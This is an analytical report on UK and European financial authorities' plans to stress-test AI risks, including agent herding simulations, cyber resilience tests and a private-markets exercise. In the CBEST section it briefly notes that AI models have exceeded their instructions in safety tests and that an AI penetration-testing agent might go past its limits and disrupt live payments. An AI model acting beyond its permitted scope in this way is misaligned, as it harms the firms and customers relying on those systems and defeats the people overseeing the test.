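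### Project Logos

Project Logos is the Bank of England's main published project on herding by AI agents. Its partners include the London centre of the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks. According to the Bank of England, the project will let central banks observe how agents built on large language models manage portfolios in a simulated market.

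A portfolio manager decides what a fund should own. In a simulation, an agent might start with £100 million in shares, gilts and cash, read that a large bank is in trouble, and choose what to sell. Researchers can then repeat the day with one thing changed. Suppose 50 agents on the same model sell £2 billion of gilts in the first hour, but 50 agents spread across five models sell only £800 million. If the result holds up over many runs, the shared model probably explains the difference. (The figures and the set-up are invented.)

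The researchers could also vary the agents' loss limits, or tell some of them to sell more slowly when the market is under strain. Because every agent can read the same news, such a simulation could test the effect of shared inputs, which Hansen and Lee's trading game left out.

Even a clear result from Project Logos would leave two large gaps. The project uses the researchers' own agents, whereas a real fund's agent has its own instructions, private data and risk limits. It could also show that agents running on the same model tend to sell together, but not how many UK funds use that model, so the Bank would still have to ask the funds.

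The project's agents are also portfolio managers, whereas Jonathan Hall of the FPC expects quantitative traders and market makers to adopt the newest technology first. If the simulated buyers always respond in the same way, the simulation will miss crashes in which market makers' agents withdraw.

The Bank had described the project's aim by July but gave no results.

### The private-markets exercise

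In private markets, investors lend to companies or buy them without using a public exchange. The Bank's second SWES examines whether credit would keep flowing to the economy if a severe global downturn hit these markets, and how the losses would affect asset managers, investors and banks. *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg story of 21 October carried by Claims Journal, reports that the Bank was then finishing the first round. The exercise is due to end in 2027.

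The scenario begins with a shock to world supply and geopolitics, which causes a deep recession. AI companies lose value and AI development is held back. This is probably the scenario that *Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test* (Lyon, 2026) described in June, in which trade fractures, inflation soars and UK output collapses.

Asking many kinds of firm about the same shock is especially useful here because private funds rely on money that investors have promised but not yet handed over. Investors in a private equity fund usually agree to provide money when the manager calls for it. In a recession, ten managers might each call for £200 million to rescue companies they own. If the same pension schemes had made all the promises, they would have to find £2 billion at once, perhaps by selling gilts. Each manager could reasonably count on the money, and only someone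 who added up the calls could predict the sales.

The exercise will still be a limited test of an AI crash, because many other assets fall in value along with AI companies. If a fund reports that it would lose 20% of its value, the Bank won't know how much of the loss is due to AI unless it asks for a breakdown or runs the scenario again with AI prices unchanged.

The scenario also leaves out the danger to private lenders if AI succeeds and takes customers from software companies. The Bank would need a different scenario, with rapid progress in AI, to test for that.

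### Rehearsing a crisis

In October 2026, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group ran an industry-wide simulation of disruption at a global cloud provider, according to Business Quarter. In such exercises, the organisers usually reveal an invented incident in stages and the participants decide what they would do, while real services keep running.

This is a good way to find confusion between organisations. For example, two banks may each expect the other to keep a shared service going, or a cloud company may send its updates to engineers but not to the executives who must decide whether to suspend payments. It is less useful for checking claims about technology, because a bank can say in a meeting that it would switch to another provider in four hours without having to show that it could.

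Business Quarter gives no results and mentions no role for AI in the simulation. The exercise is still relevant to AI, because a bank's AI tools usually stop working when the cloud service they run on fails. The same group had already published an agreed baseline for dividing security work between AI suppliers and financial firms. A rehearsal could show whether that division makes sense to the people who have to use it.

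In another exercise, due in December, the financial authorities themselves will practise coordinating their responses to several cyber incidents at once, all involving frontier AI. No report of it had appeared by 5 December.

The authorities have different jobs, so they may want different things in a crisis. Suppose attackers have stopped payments at one bank and may have altered records at a clearing house. The FCA might want both firms to tell their customers quickly, but the National Cyber Security Centre might want to say little while it traces the attackers. The Bank of England would need to know whether the payment problem was about to become a shortage of cash, and the Treasury would have to decide what ministers should tell the public. Officials could settle this by telephone if they faced one incident at a time, but with five on the same afternoon they would need to have agreed beforehand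 who decides and which firm gets help first.

The December exercise requires little from firms, and the authorities can repeat it when the threat changes. It will show how well officials work together, but not whether banks could restore their systems.

### CBEST and the 2027 cyber test

The Bank is updating CBEST, its programme of staged attacks on individual firms, to reflect what attackers can now do. UK Finance (2026) reported in July that the Bank was considering AI scenarios for CBEST and for STAR-FS, a similar scheme in which firms manage more of the testing themselves. Including them in STAR-FS could bring AI-assisted attacks into more firms' tests, since regulators have time to supervise only a few CBEST assessments a year.

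Testers who imitate AI-assisted attackers could try many more ways into a bank and move faster once inside, which would show the bank whether its security staff can keep up. But CBEST uses live systems. A human tester who finds a route into the payment system knows to stop there, but an AI agent might carry on and interrupt real payments. AI models have already gone beyond their instructions in safety tests, so testers will probably have to limit what an agent may do, which makes the attack less realistic.

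CBEST tests one firm at a time, while CORST covers several. The Bank of England announced in its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November that CORST will include a scenario involving frontier AI in 2027. Business Quarter reports that the test will examine what AI-related disruption could do to financial stability, and how firms and the wider sector would respond and restore services.

The 2024 test covered an attack on settlement. If the 2027 scenario follows the Bank's July thinking, it will involve trouble at several firms and their suppliers at the same time. That is harder to recover from because many recovery plans assume that other firms and suppliers are still operating. For example, a bank that can't send payments may plan to borrow staff from a supplier, cash from another bank and transaction records from a clearing house. That plan fails if all three are under attack too.

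The 2027 test is likely to reveal more about recovery than about AI. AI mainly changes how many firms attackers can reach and how much time those firms have, so the designers need to include the number of victims and the speed of the attack in the scenario to avoid largely repeating the 2024 test.

### What is still untested

The table sets these exercises against the four things that an "AI-specific" test could mean.

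| Exercise | Status in early December 2026 | AI causes the shock | AI amplifies a shock | Firms run their own AI systems | AI companies lose value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Logos | Under way, no results reported | No | In a simulation, without firms | No | No |
| Private-markets SWES | Under way, ends in 2027 | No | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, in a wider recession |
| Cloud simulation | Held in October, no results reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | No |
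| Exercise for authorities | Due in December | Yes, cyber incidents | Not reported | No | No |
| CBEST revision | Under way | Yes, cyber attacks | No | Not reported | No |
| 2027 CORST | Planned | Yes, operational disruption | Not reported | Not reported | No |

The "Yes" entries for AI as a cause all concern cyber attacks and operational failures. The committee asked for readiness for "AI-driven market shocks", but no exercise yet starts with one, such as trading agents acting on a false report of a bank failure. Project Logos may show how agents amplify a shock, but firms are not known to be taking part. The published plans do not require any firm to test its own trading agent against falling prices and bad news.

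The tests also leave out banks' credit models, several of which could share a flaw. The capital test is the natural place to look for one. The Bank could give each bank's model the same invented borrowers and compare the answers. If eight out of ten models approved the same bad loans, the Bank would have found a shared weakness without simulating a crisis. It has not announced such a plan.

On payments, the authorities have so far produced a detailed staff study, alongside one on trading. The July report cites the International Monetary Fund's point that an AI system may respond differently to the same request, whereas a payment system has to give predictable and legally certain results. As an invented example, suppose AI agents make five million payments a day, averaging £200, and get one in a thousand wrong. Banks would have to sort out 5,000 disputed payments a day, worth £1 million, which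 they could manage. If a faulty update to a shared model raised the error rate to one in ten, banks would face £100 million of disputed payments in a day, and some recipients would already have spent the money. A stress test could show whether banks have the staff and cash to correct the errors.

The next SWES could fill some of these gaps. The people who spoke to Bloomberg in October were less definite than its headline. One said that turmoil caused by AI was among the options for the exercise, another that the Bank had made no decisions, and a third that there were other options. If the Bank chose AI, launched the exercise in mid-2027 and took 17 months, as it did the first time, it would report in late 2028, almost three years after the committee asked.

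### The European Central Bank and the Financial Stability Board

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, shares most of the Bank of England's worries. Its November 2026 review has long articles on AI adoption and on how AI affects cyber security. In the foreword, the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, wrote that banks might have little direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets but could still suffer through their links with other financial firms. The Bank of England is trying to measure such links in its private-markets exercise.

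Two of the ECB's stress tests offer useful methods, although none of its tests has been about AI. In 2024 it asked 109 banks how they would recover from a cyber attack that had damaged the databases of their main systems, and it required 28 of them to carry out a real recovery test and prove that it had worked. The 2027 CORST could also require such tests, which give stronger evidence than a bank's description of its plans.

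For 2026 the ECB chose a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk. Each bank starts with a loss, a fall of at least three percentage points in its main capital ratio, and looks for events that could cause it, whereas an ordinary test starts with an event and works out the loss. A reverse test would let firms help the Bank think up a scenario for an AI-driven crash, a problem Hall had described to MPs. The Bank could ask a trading firm what its AI agents would have to do to lose £500 million in a day, and which of the firm's controls would stop them. If ten firms named the same event, the Bank could use it as the scenario.

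The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from many countries. It works through reports and recommendations, and cannot order a bank to take part in a test. It has published reports on AI in finance since 2017, and in June 2026 it began consulting on sound practices for firms that adopt AI.

The Bank is further along than the Board in planning tests of actual firms. But international work matters more for trading agents than for most of the Bank's other concerns, because a fund in New York can sell gilts through an agent that no UK authority supervises. A test that covered only UK firms might find that those firms behaved well but miss most of the selling.

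### Should the Bank wait?

The best argument for waiting is that there is little to test yet, because the FPC still sees only limited use of agents in systemically important functions. A full test of trading agents in 2026 would have required many specialists to study a small part of the market when they were needed to deal with existing cyber threats.

The models also change quickly. In July the Bank cited estimates by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. The latest models could complete, about half the time, software tasks that would take a human expert 16 hours. That length had been doubling roughly every four months since 2023. If it kept doubling at that rate for 17 months, the time the first SWES took, it would reach about 300 hours. A model that could do so much more might well trade differently from the one the Bank had tested, though the trend may not last,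 and skill at software tasks is not the same as behaviour in a falling market.

A poor test could even do harm. Suppose an AI agent has a one-in-ten chance of selling everything each time a crisis is simulated. If a firm runs the simulation only ten times, there is about a 35% chance that the test will miss the problem. The firm's managers might then give the agent more money to trade with, and cite the test when anyone objected. MPs might also stop asking questions once the authorities could show them an AI stress test, however poor.

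The use of agents could, however, grow a lot during a test. If agents placed 5% of the orders in a market and their share doubled every six months, they would place about 36% by the time a 17-month test produced results. These numbers are invented, and adoption could be much slower. But the FPC expects the risks to rise, and a regulator who waits until agents are important before starting a test won't get results until well after that.

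Remedies take even longer. In July 2026, more than three years after launching its first SWES, the Bank was still exploring how to act on the findings and make borrowing in the gilt market more resilient, even though it knew that market well.

Events in cyber security support both sides. The authorities issued their joint statement within about six weeks of Mythos's release, so they can move quickly when the evidence is strong. But the cross-firm test will not take place until 2027. If trading agents improved as suddenly as AI models' hacking ability did, the Bank could warn firms within weeks but would have no test results to help it decide which warning to give.

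The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Findings about a particular agent go out of date when its supplier replaces the model, so a large exercise to measure how today's agents behave would be poor value. But much of what the Bank needs first would last longer, including the simulated market, an agreement with firms on how to connect their agents to it, and records of which real orders came from agents and which models those agents use.

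The Bank could start with a pilot. Four or five trading firms that already use agents heavily could run them through the ten-day scenario from the first SWES, on their own computers, and report what the agents bought and sold. With so few firms, the Bank could not draw conclusions about the whole market, and it should say so when it publishes the results. But it would learn how long the work takes, how much the answers vary between runs, and what a larger test would cost.

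An even simpler step would be for the Bank to ask twenty large firms to list the gilt orders their AI agents had placed in the previous month, with the model behind each one. If most firms could not produce the list within a week, the Bank would know that in a real crisis it could not tell which sales came from AI agents.
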